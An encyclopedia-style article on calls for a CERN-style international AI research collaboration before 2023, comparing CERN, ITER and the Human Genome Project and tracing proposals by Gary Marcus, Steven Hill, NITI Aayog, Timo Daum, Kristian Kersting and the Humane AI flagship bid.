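# Calls for a CERN-style international research collaboration on AI before 2023

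## CERN, ITER and the Human Genome Project: what the comparisons refer to

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed research institution in which several states would pool money, staff and computers to work on artificial intelligence. The name comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva. Between 2017 and 2022, scientists, policy analysts and officials put forward several plans under this or a similar name, but none had produced a joint laboratory by the end of 2022. The people who used the name wanted quite different institutions. Discussions of these plans also refer to ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003.

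A pooled laboratory fits the name "CERN-style" most closely. It is a single research body that several states fund and govern, with its own facilities and a joint research programme. It is usually an intergovernmental organisation, which states create by agreement and which has its own legal personality, budget and governing council. A hub is a more modest central site with shared equipment for visiting researchers, and it may or may not employ its own scientists. A network of excellence has no central site. A grant links existing laboratories, and their researchers keep their employers. Such a network can start without a treaty, but it leaves most laboratories with roughly the equipment they had before.

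People often discuss advisory panels and regulators alongside laboratories such as CERN, but neither does the research itself. An advisory panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reviews other people's findings and reports to governments. A regulator sets rules and checks whether others obey them, as a medicines agency does before a drug reaches the market. A government could want all three. A laboratory makes something, so it raises its own questions about what to make, who pays and who may use the result.

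### CERN

CERN took about five years to get from an idea to a treaty in force. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the founding documents, starting with a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a cultural conference in Lausanne in 1949. A resolution of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, followed in 1950. In February 1952 a group of European states set up a council to plan the laboratory. The conference record on the Dutch legal site Overheid.nl lists the twelve states that then approved the founding convention: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. The convention opened for signature in Paris on 1 July 1953 and took effect in September 1954.

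The CERN physicist Schukraft (2004), in *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration*, describes CERN's main official aim as pooling European resources for basic research that no single country could afford. He thinks the founders' less openly stated motives mattered at least as much: keeping Europe competitive in science and technology, stopping its best-educated people from leaving, and rebuilding trust between countries that had been at war less than ten years earlier. Competitiveness was therefore one of the original reasons for CERN, though later admirers tend to remember the peaceful science.

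CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) restricts the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work closely related to it. CERN may not do work for the military, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The phrase about pure research was in the convention before the 1971 amendments, as it appears in the text printed in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1953). The restriction probably made agreement easier, because states were sharing knowledge about particles that none of them expected to sell or to use against a neighbour soon. Even so, the convention lets a member withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security.

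CERN's member states govern it through a Council, and each may send up to two delegates. Every state has one vote, whatever it pays. Under the version of the CERN convention in force since 1971, a simple majority settles most questions, the budget needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting, and a large new programme needs two-thirds of all members. Admitting a new member requires unanimity. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government.

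Every three years, the CERN Council sets the scale of members' contributions according to each state's average net national income over the latest three years with available statistics. It may cap any one state's share in a programme and reduce a poor state's contribution. A state that joins late pays something towards the machines that earlier members bought, and a state whose arrears exceed two years' dues normally loses its vote. The Council adopts a budget each year. In 2004, when CERN had twenty members, the budget was about one billion Swiss francs.

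That sum pays for less of the science than an outsider might expect. According to Schukraft, CERN had about 2,500 support staff but employed very few researchers, most of them for limited periods. The physicists who run the experiments work for universities and institutes in their home countries. They form collaborations to design and build detectors, funded mainly by their national agencies. ALICE, one of the four large detectors, cost about 150 million francs and brought together some 1,000 people from over 80 institutions in around 30 countries. India contributed 3 million francs and Cuba 45,000. Everyone in a collaboration has free access to its data, while outsiders have to wait for the findings, which eventually appear in the scientific literature.

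CERN's collaboration depends on its accelerator. The Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around that started up in 2008, is the only machine of its power in the world, so physicists from rival countries share it. In 2004, about a third of CERN's users came from non-member states.

An AI institution closely modelled on CERN would therefore be one very large, jointly owned computing centre. It would have a modest technical staff and visiting teams employed elsewhere, and it would be barred from military work and required to publish. In the terms above, CERN is a pooled laboratory that serves most of its scientists as a hub. A plan to hire several hundred AI researchers and house them at one site departs from this model, even if it is called a CERN for AI. Copying CERN also assumes that AI research needs a machine too expensive for any one state, an assumption that was disputed throughout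 the period.

### ITER

ITER is an engineering project with a defined target. Its reactor is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. The machine should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. The project aims to show that fusion power is feasible, but the reactor will not generate electricity. The member states hope their own industries will later build fusion power stations.

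ITER began in 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit to develop fusion together. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* gives a timeline of what followed. The United States left in 1998 over the €10 billion price. A smaller design halved the cost in 2001, and the United States rejoined in 2003. The partners were then deadlocked over the site for eighteen months before they chose Cadarache in France in 2005. They signed a treaty in 2006, twenty-one years after the summit.

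The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, is a treaty between seven parties: the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Unlike CERN's council, ITER's weights votes by each member's contribution and requires unanimity on the biggest questions, including the total budget and any change in how members share the cost. ITER must publish its scientific findings, but its rules are looser than CERN's because members first get a reasonable time to protect any intellectual property.

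Europe covers about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the six other members about 9 per cent each. According to ITER, members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, which means that each government pays its own companies to make parts and ships them to France. The vacuum vessel at the centre of the machine consists of nine steel sectors, each more than 14 metres high. Europe is making five and South Korea four, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), after they moved two from European to Korean factories in 2016.

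Contributions in kind appeal to governments because they come close to guaranteeing fair return, the contracts, jobs or facilities that a state expects in proportion to its contribution. Most of the money stays in the country, and the country's engineers learn how to build part of a fusion reactor. The treaty extends the idea to staff, whose posts should reflect what each member contributes. As host, France itself pays a fifth of the European share of construction, as much as China or the United States contributes in total.

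The same arrangement makes the total cost hard to know. Fusion for Energy, the agency that delivers Europe's share, describes the method in its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026). The members agreed in advance on a value for each package of work, and a member earns that value in credits as it reaches milestones, regardless of what the work actually costs. If a magnet costs twice as much as planned, the member that makes it pays the difference. Nobody has to add up what the seven members spend. When reporters asked the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, for a total in 2024, he declined to give one, citing the complexity of in-kind funding.

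Estimates of ITER's cost have risen steeply. The estimate for the whole project was about €5 billion in 2001 and around €15 billion in 2010, and Barabaschi put the cost of the latest delay at another €5 billion. The figures for Europe alone are more exact. The European Court of Auditors found that the estimated cost of Europe's obligations rose from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion during 2024, at constant prices. By the end of 2025 Fusion for Energy put it at €27.6 billion in that year's prices. This includes some other fusion work. Construction of ITER accounts for €23.3 billion, of which the agency had paid about €12 billion. If Europe's 45 per cent share of construction costs €23.3 billion, the whole machine would cost something like €51 billion, but this assumes that everyone else builds at European prices, and there is no good reason to think so.

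The schedule has slipped about as badly. Accounts differ on whether ITER originally promised its first plasma, the first hot gas in the chamber, for 2016 or 2018. In 2016 the council moved the date to 2025. The June 2024 plan schedules the start of research operations for 2034 and the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that matters for power production, for 2039. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) presents the delay as smaller than it looks, because the test due in 2025 would have been brief and weak, with little scientific value, and the new plan reaches the milestones that matter only three to four years later than the old one. That is a fair point about the 2016 plan, but it doesn't apply to the original dates.

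It is harder to establish how much the division of labour is to blame. ITER lists the causes as the pandemic, the difficulty of making components that nobody had built before, poor quality in design and manufacturing, and overoptimistic planning. It does not mention in-kind contributions, but it answers to the governments that make them and so has reason to avoid criticising them. An independent report in 2014 blamed management. Splitting one vessel between factories on two continents probably made quality control harder, but the evidence does not isolate its effect.

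ITER's construction has gone better lately. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh of the nine modules was installed on 25 and 26 November 2026, with the last two due by mid-2027. The sixth was installed almost six months early. ITER's council let the organisation work to the 2024 plan without formally approving it. That plan runs to 2059, but the treaty expires in 2042 and can be extended only once, by ten years.

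ITER has kept most of its members. Russia still had a role in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). The United Kingdom took part through Euratom and lost its place in the European agency when it left Euratom in 2020. In 2023 it chose to pursue its own fusion strategy rather than return.

An ITER for AI would start from an agreed product, such as a model with stated abilities or a system that meets a stated standard of reliability. One member might then supply chips, another data, and a third the testing. Each government could spend its money at home, which makes this the easiest of the three approaches to justify to a finance ministry. It also looks the least suited to AI. ITER's engineers could settle on a design and take decades to build it because the underlying physics would not change. When these proposals were made, frontier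 models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time) went out of date within a year or two.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was a collaboration among research centres that each answered to their own funder, with no treaty, council of states or common budget. Two American agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, launched it in 1990, planning to spend about three billion dollars over fifteen years. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for much of the British share. About twenty centres eventually took part, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Germany and China.

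The work suited this arrangement because it was easy to divide. The human genome is about three billion DNA letters long. Researchers cut it into overlapping fragments of roughly 150,000 letters, mapped where each fragment belonged, and divided the regions among the centres. A centre in Cambridge and one in St Louis could work independently for months and still combine their results. In practice, a handful of large centres did most of the sequencing because their machines and experience lowered their costs.

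Such a loose federation needed a rule to stop centres from duplicating work or withholding data. In February 1996 the leading scientists and funders met in Bermuda and agreed that centres would automatically post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters in a public database, preferably within 24 hours, and submit finished sequence immediately. All of it would be free for anyone to use. Guidelines in the United States had previously allowed researchers up to six months to release data. The Bermuda rules had no legal force as an international agreement, but funders could make compliance a condition of the next grant, which gave laboratories that depended on grants a strong incentive to comply.

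The Human Genome Project's rules on sharing data went well beyond CERN's practice. A CERN collaboration keeps its data private until it has analysed them, and its members get the credit for what they find. A genome centre released its sequence before it had written a paper, so a competitor could in principle publish first.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private competitor to the Human Genome Project. The company, soon to be called Celera, would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the public budget. It skipped the slow mapping stage, broke the whole genome into pieces at once and used computers to put them back in order. Celera planned to sell access to its database and to patent some of the genes it found. The Bermuda rules also allowed it to download the public project's data every night and combine them with its own, which it did. The public scientists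 received nothing comparable in return, and the two sides argued for years about how much Celera's result depended on the public data.

The public project reacted by speeding up. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding within days of Venter's announcement. The American agencies moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and added an earlier goal, a rough "working draft". They later moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. In June of that year, Bill Clinton announced the public draft and Venter's at the White House. The public draft still had many gaps, and the centres worked until April 2003 to fill them.

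The rivalry over the human genome offers evidence to both sides of the later argument about AI. It produced a usable sequence sooner than the public programme had promised, but it also led that careful programme to put speed ahead of completeness for a while. This was a mild form of what people who study AI risk call race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work in order to finish first. In genomics, haste led to a patchy draft, which the centres could repair afterwards.

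Applied to AI, the genome model would be a network of existing laboratories, each funded by its own government and required to release data, code and trained models almost immediately. It would be cheap and quick to set up, and funders could enforce the release rule without parliamentary ratification. But the genome was a finite sequence that everyone agreed how to divide, whereas AI research has no defined end. The release rule would also help private rivals as much as it helped Celera, which is awkward for a government that hopes to catch up with them.

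### Three aims

The proposals of 2017 to 2022 aimed at safety, competitiveness and openness, often in the same document. Safety means lowering the chance that advanced AI causes serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. A joint laboratory might help by studying how to make AI systems reliable, or by replacing several rival projects with a shared one and so reducing the pressure to race. Competitiveness means giving the paying states the researchers, companies and compute (the processing power for training and running AI systems) to keep up with others, which for European authors mostly meant the United States and China. Openness means making results, data, models and compute available to people who do not work for a large technology company and whose governments may not have helped fund the project.

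A laboratory can serve more than one of these purposes. CERN helped Europe compete and also published its findings. Those goals hardly conflict in particle physics, because learning about a new particle first brings no commercial advantage. They conflict sooner in AI, where a published method is as useful to a competitor as to the state that paid for it. It may also be useful to someone who intends harm, a problem that the researchers most worried about AI risk addressed directly.

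The three precedents are also least relevant to the aim of safety. None was founded out of fear of what its research might lead to, although CERN and ITER have to protect people from radiation, as any such site does, and the genome project set aside money to study the ethics of its own work. People who wanted a CERN for AI on safety grounds were proposing to use CERN's funding and governance model for a purpose CERN has never had.

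## Gary Marcus's 2017 call for an international AI mission

Gary Marcus, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, made the first prominent call for a CERN for AI at a United Nations conference in Geneva in June 2017, and repeated it in the New York Times that July. He thought that AI research had stalled and that a few companies would own whatever came next, and he proposed an international laboratory as the answer to both problems. Safety had little to do with his proposal. The conference report and the newspaper article are the two oldest entries in *CERN for AI*, a list of writings on the idea kept by CLAIRE, a network of European researchers.

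Marcus had worked in both settings he criticised. He spent two decades as an academic, studying how children learn language, among other things, and then founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought. He had also been criticising deep learning in print since 2012. In deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, a large network of simple computing units adjusts itself, example by example, until it captures the statistical patterns in its data.

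### The talk in Geneva

The AI for Good Global Summit brought some 500 people to the headquarters of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, from 7 to 9 June 2017. Much of the first day was enthusiastic, but Marcus told the audience that he meant to provoke. He said deep learning could handle tasks that take a person less than a second, such as recognising a golf ball, given enough labelled examples. The field, he said, had made much less progress on reasoning, common sense and language. In one example, recorded in ITU's captions of the talk, he said no search engine could work out what transistors cost when Apple released the Mac Plus, because that required combining two facts.

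Marcus's proposal rested on three premises. First, intelligence has too many components for one laboratory, so psychologists, specialists in neural networks, researchers in older kinds of AI and experts in software security would have to work together. Second, AI should be a public good, but it was on course to belong to "one corporation or eight individuals or something like that". He complained that Google was patenting basic ideas, some of them older than Google. Third, neither companies nor universities were set up to make the next advance, because companies commercialised the latest academic discoveries and academic groups worked too much on their own. He pointed to nearby CERN, where thousands of researchers were "tackling problems that industry might otherwise neglect" (quoted in TelecomTV's *Reality check*, 2017), and suggested that AI might need something similar.

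*Panellists At UN* (Kenny, 2017) reports that two days later, Robert Opp of the World Food Programme asked who would pay for such an institution, and whether a government agency would have to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that it would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed. That made the idea sound affordable, but it also removed the best reason for copying CERN, which is that its members share the cost of an accelerator. If AI needed no such machine, a government could hire the researchers at home.

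ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), the official record, mentions the idea only briefly. A list of strategies suggested by one of sixteen discussion groups includes a "CERN for AI", in brackets, as an example of an institution for collaboration.

### The New York Times article

Marcus set out the argument more fully in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*, which the New York Times published on 29 July 2017 and Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper, reprinted in English. He began by arguing that AI performed worse than its publicity suggested. Computers had beaten people at chess, Go and poker, but robots fell over while opening doors and prototype driverless cars kept needing human help. An image-recognition system that could tell dog breeds apart might mistake a pattern of yellow and black stripes for a school bus. No machine could reliably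 read at a sixth-grade level (age eleven or twelve).

He blamed this on a lack of top-down knowledge, meaning an understanding of how the world works. Deep learning was very good at bottom-up knowledge, which comes in through the senses, such as the pattern of light on the retina. Marcus's three-year-old daughter had once worked out, without trial and error, that she could leave a café chair backwards through the gap between the seat and the back. As far as he knew, she had never seen anyone do it. He supposed she was relying on a rough theory of her own body and of how one object passes through a hole in another. A deep-learning system had no such theory, so it could not tell a child from her reflection in a bowl of water. Marcus wanted a new approach that gave the two kinds of knowledge equal weight.

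After making this scientific criticism, Marcus argued that existing laboratories could not solve the problem. He said university laboratories were too small. Corporate laboratories such as Google's and Facebook's had the resources, but they were under pressure to deliver quarterly results, so they worked on placing advertisements or screening videos for offensive content. Even Google Translate, which he admired as a trick, matched phrases across languages statistically without understanding them.

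Marcus used machine reading to illustrate his claim about size. He divided it into three components: natural language processing, which includes parsing sentences into words and phrases; knowledge representation, which connects a sentence's content with information from elsewhere; and inference, which works out what the writer left implicit. He wrote that each component was a lifetime's work for any one university laboratory, and that a machine would need all three at once to be able to read.

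Reading also suited an international mission because Marcus considered it essential to any truly intelligent system, and because teaching machines to read was a far more definite goal than advancing AI. He envied CERN's physicists their "ambitious, tightly defined projects", such as the search for the Higgs boson, as much as their billions of dollars. He thought even the largest open effort in AI, OpenAI, was tiny compared with CERN. OpenAI then had about fifty staff and some funding from Elon Musk.

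Marcus ended the article by hoping that the mission would make AI a public good "rather than the property of a privileged few". He gave no budget, site or list of member states. He explained why scientists should want the institution but gave governments very little reason to pay for it.

### What language models did to the argument

In a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, Marcus still supported the plan but had narrowed it. He said that others had taken up versions of his suggestion but had left out the part he considered essential, a mission that would rally many people around one problem. He chose language understanding for medicine. Researchers publish far more medical papers than anyone can read, and he thought it would be enormously useful to have a machine that could read an experiment, check whether it had a control group,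 understand the result and combine it with another study's. He thought no university group or start-up could build one, and that Google might put in some money but probably not enough. He also envied CERN's culture, in which people gave up some personal credit for the sake of a shared machine.

By then OpenAI, which Marcus had called tiny, was pursuing a rival approach to language. In 2020 it had released GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion adjustable connections that had learned to continue any piece of text. Marcus told the Carnegie Council that such models were the wrong foundation. GPT-3 would generate text agreeing that it was a person and, seconds later, that it was a computer. When given a story about someone drinking cranberry juice mixed with grape juice, it added that the drinker was now dead. He argued that more data would not fix this because the model had no internal representation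 of the world to check its sentences against. He wanted hybrids that combined neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, along with a large store of knowledge that nobody had much incentive to build alone.

Marcus's scientific premise that no machine reads as well as a twelve-year-old is now very hard to maintain. In 2026 a commercial chatbot can summarise a story, explain who is chasing whom in a photograph, or look up what transistors cost in 1986. It can also read a clinical trial, identify the control group and compare the findings with another trial's, which is roughly the job Marcus had in mind for his medical institute. Such systems still sometimes invent details, so the word "reliably" in his 2017 article makes his position somewhat easier to defend.

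How companies got there matters more to the case for a laboratory than the fact that they did. Marcus had assumed that someone would have to build the parts of reading separately and then join them. Developers of language models mostly skipped that stage. They train one large network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of inference together, because all of them help it predict. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions. The transformer, the design that made this practical, came from Google, one of the companies Marcus expected to stay busy with advertisements. Google's researchers posted their paper on 12 June 2017, three days after the Geneva summit closed.

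Marcus has not conceded the larger point. In the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a later conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, he argues that the field is quietly giving up on the idea that scale alone is enough. His argument has some merit. Developers now add web search, code execution and extensive training on step-by-step problems, and some of these additions resemble the hybrids he was asking for. But they don't support his institutional argument. Whether scale or the additions deserve the credit, individual companies combined them in-house, which he had said would not happen.

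The argument about ownership has held up much better. A handful of companies own the strongest models and decide who may use them and on what terms. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit that promised openness, never gave Marcus official access to GPT-3, so he had to test it by other means. Some developers let anyone download their trained models, which serves part of his aim, but they could stop releasing new ones.

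Public ownership is also harder to justify to a finance ministry now. In 2017 Marcus could tell governments that the machine they wanted would not exist unless they paid for it. A public laboratory would now have to justify building something that companies already sell. It would also need a great deal of compute, contrary to what Marcus and Russell thought in Geneva. That need makes AI more like particle physics and strengthens the comparison with CERN on a point Marcus had dismissed.

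Marcus returned to the subject in 2023 with the essay *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*. By then, other people had been reworking the idea for five years.

### Hill, NITI Aayog, Daum and Kersting

Marcus's most direct follower was the American writer Steven Hill. In *Why we need a CERN for AI*, an article for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Hill (2018) repeated the case against small university laboratories and narrow corporate ones but dropped Marcus's goal of teaching machines to read. He wanted an international consortium for pure AI research that would develop a basic architecture, a common technical foundation that smaller university and company projects could build on. It would publish its results so that more countries could benefit.

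He took much of the detail from Philipp Slusallek, a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Slusallek complained that research groups each built their own methods, infrastructure and datasets, with no common platform for combining them. He compared the remedy to the Human Genome Project rather than to CERN. The platform should be open and flexible, with open data where possible, and should also pass results to industry for commercial use. These two goals conflict, as the genome scientists had found when Celera took their data every night, and Hill did not say how the consortium would handle this.

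Hill also added a geopolitical argument. He described a race in which states and companies guarded their research as trade or military secrets, and offered the consortium as an alternative to a trade war or an arms race. He noted that Alibaba alone was investing $15 billion in AI and quantum computing, compared with €1.5 billion for a recent European Commission initiative. These figures show how much money a public consortium would have needed to make a difference, but Hill did not estimate what his would cost.

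A month later, in June 2018, the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, picked up the phrase in its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which CLAIRE includes among the writings on a CERN for AI. The strategy suggested new research centres within India and a supranational agency that would direct research at the largest unsolved problems in AI. Such an agency would steer and fund research, so it need not be a pooled laboratory. The idea probably appealed to India because the country had many engineers but no company on the scale of Google or Alibaba, so it stood to gain from research that others could not keep to themselves.

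Timo Daum, a German university teacher who writes about the digital economy, came to the idea from the political left. He proposed a CERN for AI in a 2019 book about AI and capitalism and presented it that November at DESY, a particle physics centre in Hamburg. In *A CERN for Artificial Intelligence*, Daum wanted people to take seriously both CERN's form as a public institution and the design of the World Wide Web, which a CERN scientist invented and CERN let everyone use for free. The result would be a transparent, publicly owned AI that served the world's inhabitants. Daum's argument uses only the second of Marcus's three premises. It does not depend on deep learning having stalled, so the success of language models does not undermine it and arguably makes it more pressing.

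Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called for a "European Organization for AI Research" in *To the moon and back again* (Kersting, 2021), a column for the newspaper Die Welt. The organization would look for the fundamental laws of intelligent behaviour and publish its findings. Its main task would be to combine deep learning with reasoning, much as Marcus had urged, and so reduce AI's energy use.

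Kersting cited an estimate that training GPT-3 had taken 190,000 kilowatt-hours, about as much as driving a car to the Moon and back, whereas a human brain runs on 20 watts. He admitted that CERN uses more than 6,000 times as much energy every year as GPT-3's training did, but thought its discoveries justified this. He also observed that very few AI groups had the equipment to train a model like GPT-3. This is a stronger argument for a shared facility than the energy figures, since most groups could have used one whether or not anyone ever found the laws of intelligence.

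Kersting also proposed a narrower membership than Marcus. Marcus had asked an audience from UN agencies for a global collaboration. Kersting wrote that Germany and Europe must start, and he opened with a German politician's hope that inventors from around the world would come to them again.

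## The Humane AI flagship: a ten-year, billion-euro plan

Unlike Hill and Marcus, the German computer scientist Philipp Slusallek, whose ideas Hill had borrowed, put a price on a CERN for AI. According to CLAIRE's list, he published an article on 8 January 2018 on the OECD Forum, a discussion site run by an organisation of mostly rich countries. In its title, he asked whether we need a "CERN for AI". The following month, in his slides *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, he gave that name to a bid for EU research money. The project, Humane AI, would spend €100 million a year for ten years, starting in 2019 or 2020.

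### The child in front of the car

Slusallek's group at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, builds simulations, and his case for a joint effort began with self-driving cars. Carmakers increasingly rely on machine learning to make these cars react correctly in emergencies, but machine learning needs many examples and emergencies are rare. Slusallek's example was a child stepping in front of the car, running or hesitating, in sunshine or in rain. Nobody can collect enough real recordings to cover these variations, let alone stage them.

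Slusallek contrasted driving with the board game Go. In 2017 DeepMind had described a program that became extremely strong at Go by playing against itself. The programmers could give it the rules, so it could simulate as many games as it needed. Nobody can write down the rules of a street, so researchers would first have to learn them from real data, in pieces that he called partial models. One might describe how pedestrians move, another how surfaces look in different light, and another how traffic behaves.

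A simulator would then combine the partial models into a scenario, such as the child and the car, and generate many specific versions of it. For each version, it would produce the camera images and other sensor readings that a real car would receive, already labelled with what they show. The car's software would train on these. Engineers would keep checking the simulation against real driving, and where the two differed, they would correct the models and retrain the software.

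The same simulator could test finished cars. Slusallek wanted a "Virtual TÜV", named after the inspection bodies that certify vehicles in Germany. He pointed to a 2016 test of automatic braking by the German motoring club ADAC, in which the systems had trouble with pedestrians at night and with moving legs. At least some of the cars handled the hard cases, which suggests that the problem was solvable and that some manufacturers were further along than others.

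Each partial model is a research field in itself. Slusallek's group had a government-funded project solely on pedestrian behaviour in critical situations. He thought that AI research had produced many promising partial results, but that they were "largely islands". He planned for each academic partner to concentrate on one partial model while the network integrated them. This division of labour explains why he cited the Human Genome Project as well as CERN. Genome centres had divided a large job and fitted the pieces together without a central machine. He told Hill that progress in genomics would have been impossible without such coordination, which is too strong, given how far Celera got on its own. CERN probably appealed to him for its permanence. The genome scientists could stop when they had finished the sequence, but somebody has to maintain the partial models because streets, vehicles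 and sensors keep changing.

Slusallek improves on Marcus's argument by identifying something that laboratories could share. The weakest part of his argument is the assumption that no single group could build the simulator. Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, was already running a large one in 2017. But a company has much less reason to let competitors or regulators use its simulator than to build it, and a regulator can hardly rely on a test that the manufacturer designed. The need for a public test centre was therefore a stronger argument for public money than the difficulty of building the simulator.

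### What a flagship was

Slusallek hoped to get the money from the FET Flagships, a scheme for "future and emerging technologies" within Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. In *Preparatory Actions for FET Flagships*, Hogenhout (2017) presented the scheme to potential applicants on behalf of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A flagship would cost about €1 billion, last about ten years and pursue one ambitious scientific goal. According to Scientific American's *Europe's Next Big-Budget Science Projects*, the Commission paid half and expected the researchers to raise the rest. On those terms, about €50 million of Humane AI's €100 million a year would have come from the EU.

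A flagship was structured as a very large network of excellence, not a pooled laboratory. Humane AI's plans in early 2019 were even further from a laboratory. Scientific American reported that the team envisaged a funding agency that would choose among applications for AI that enhances human abilities in fields such as medicine and transport. Research groups might have received grants from this agency, but they would not have had a shared facility like CERN's accelerator.

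The scheme's best-known project, the Human Brain Project, was also a warning. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram announced a plan to reproduce the entire workings of the human brain in a supercomputer, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. The Commission chose the project as one of its first two flagships in 2013. Sixteen months after the launch, it had to reorganise following a public row in which neuroscientists called its management autocratic. In 2017 expert reviewers concluded that it and the other early flagship, on the material graphene, were producing excellent science, but criticised some management practices and poor links with national research programmes.

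The quarrel shows the risk of committing a billion euros to one vision in a field that has not agreed on its methods. The people running the project decide whose approach gets the money, and those who lose have few other places to apply for funding on that scale. In 2018, AI researchers disagreed at least as much about whether deep learning could lead to general intelligence. The Commission had evidently noticed the danger. The call for new flagships, *Preparatory Actions for new FET Flagships* (listed on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects), required a governance plan "based on lessons learned from the present Flagships".

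### From 33 bids to six

The Commission began looking for new flagships in 2016 with a public consultation, which produced 24 ideas. In *Preparing for Future FET Flagships*, de Touzalin (2017), deputy head of the Commission's flagships unit, set out a timeline for choosing among candidates. It listed four to six candidates by 2020 and one or two new flagships from 2021, the latter with a question mark. Slusallek's starting date was a year or two earlier than any the Commission was considering.

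A second presentation, de Touzalin's *State of play of Future Flagships* (2017), sets out the rules. Bids competed in three areas (digital technology, health, and energy and climate), with one or two winners in each. In the first stage, teams submitted 20 pages by 20 February 2018, and five experts judged each bid without ranking it against the others. Teams that passed submitted 50 pages by 18 September, and a panel ranked these longer bids. A bid needed at least four points out of five for its science, four for its expected impact and three for its practical plan. Winners received only a "preparatory action", a grant of about €1 million to spend a year working out the full proposal.

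Thirty-three consortia applied, sixteen reached the second stage, and in December 2018 the Commission chose six, including Humane AI. *A European Vision for AI*, which Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek wrote as the founding document of CLAIRE, reports that two other AI-related bids, one on robotics and one on language technology, also reached the second stage. Neither was chosen. Two of the winners were in health and two in solar energy, so the digital places must have gone to Humane AI and to Time Machine, a plan to digitise Europe's archives and museum collections. The robotics and language teams were probably competing for the same two places. Europe's AI researchers had entered three separate bids, which lends some support to Slusallek's complaint about islands.

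DFKI's press release on the award, *HumanE AI*, describes a consortium of 35 universities, research centres and companies. The consortium wanted to build AI that extends human abilities instead of replacing people, and that can explain its decisions and understand social situations. DFKI also promised competitive advantages for European industry and less dependence on technology that fits badly with European values. Self-driving cars were now one application among many, alongside finance, health and education. The shared simulator remained at most as a general aim of "learning complex world models". The broader programme gave more partners a reason to join, but made it harder to explain what they would build that required them to work together.

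The grant was €999,250, according to *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans by Understanding Us*, a page in Finland's research database, Research.fi. It was split among so many partners that it could pay for meetings and drafting but hardly for research. The Technical University of Berlin got €7,500, for example, and the electronics company Philips got €27,500. Work began on 1 March 2019. The schedule in the European Commission's *Preparatory Actions for FET Flagships* (2019) included workshops in June and December, a first version of the research and organisation plan in September, and a global summit in February 2020, where the team would present the final version.

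### The Commission stops launching flagships

By the time of that summit, there was no longer a flagship to compete for. Hogenhout had warned applicants at the end of a September 2017 presentation that a preparatory action "does not imply any commitment for FP9". FP9 was the working name for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027.

The European Commission's staff gave a clearer signal in the summer of 2018, when the second-stage teams were still writing their bids. Their *FAQs on Horizon Europe* (2018) stated that the current flagships would continue and that "new areas will be considered in the definition of missions". The paper did not bind the Commission, but it described what then happened quite accurately.

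In the new programme, a mission was a group of projects working towards a measurable goal, such as an ocean free of plastic, by a set date. It would have no budget line of its own, and any qualified group could apply for each part of the work. Humane AI, by contrast, was a fixed group of partners that wanted ten years of money for a broad research agenda. In March 2019 the Commission listed five mission areas: adaptation to climate change, cancer, healthy oceans, carbon-neutral cities, and soil and food. None was about AI, though Humane AI could have contributed to any of them.

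The Commission's decision to launch none of the six candidates became public in the spring of 2019, about ten weeks after the preparatory work began. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Europe abandons plans for ‘flagship’ billion-euro research projects* (2019) had relayed the news by 15 May, and Chemistry World's *European commission to scrap €1 billion research flagships* noted that the decision came in the middle of the selection. The three existing flagships, on graphene, the brain and quantum technologies, kept their support.

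*Horizon Europe* (Buggenhout, 2020), a presentation by the head of the flagships unit, quotes the much gentler official wording that the European Parliament and the member states agreed for the new programme. Under that wording, the preparatory actions will "feed the Strategic Planning process" and help to shape later missions, partnerships and ordinary calls. In other words, the Commission would read the six plans but fund none of them as written.

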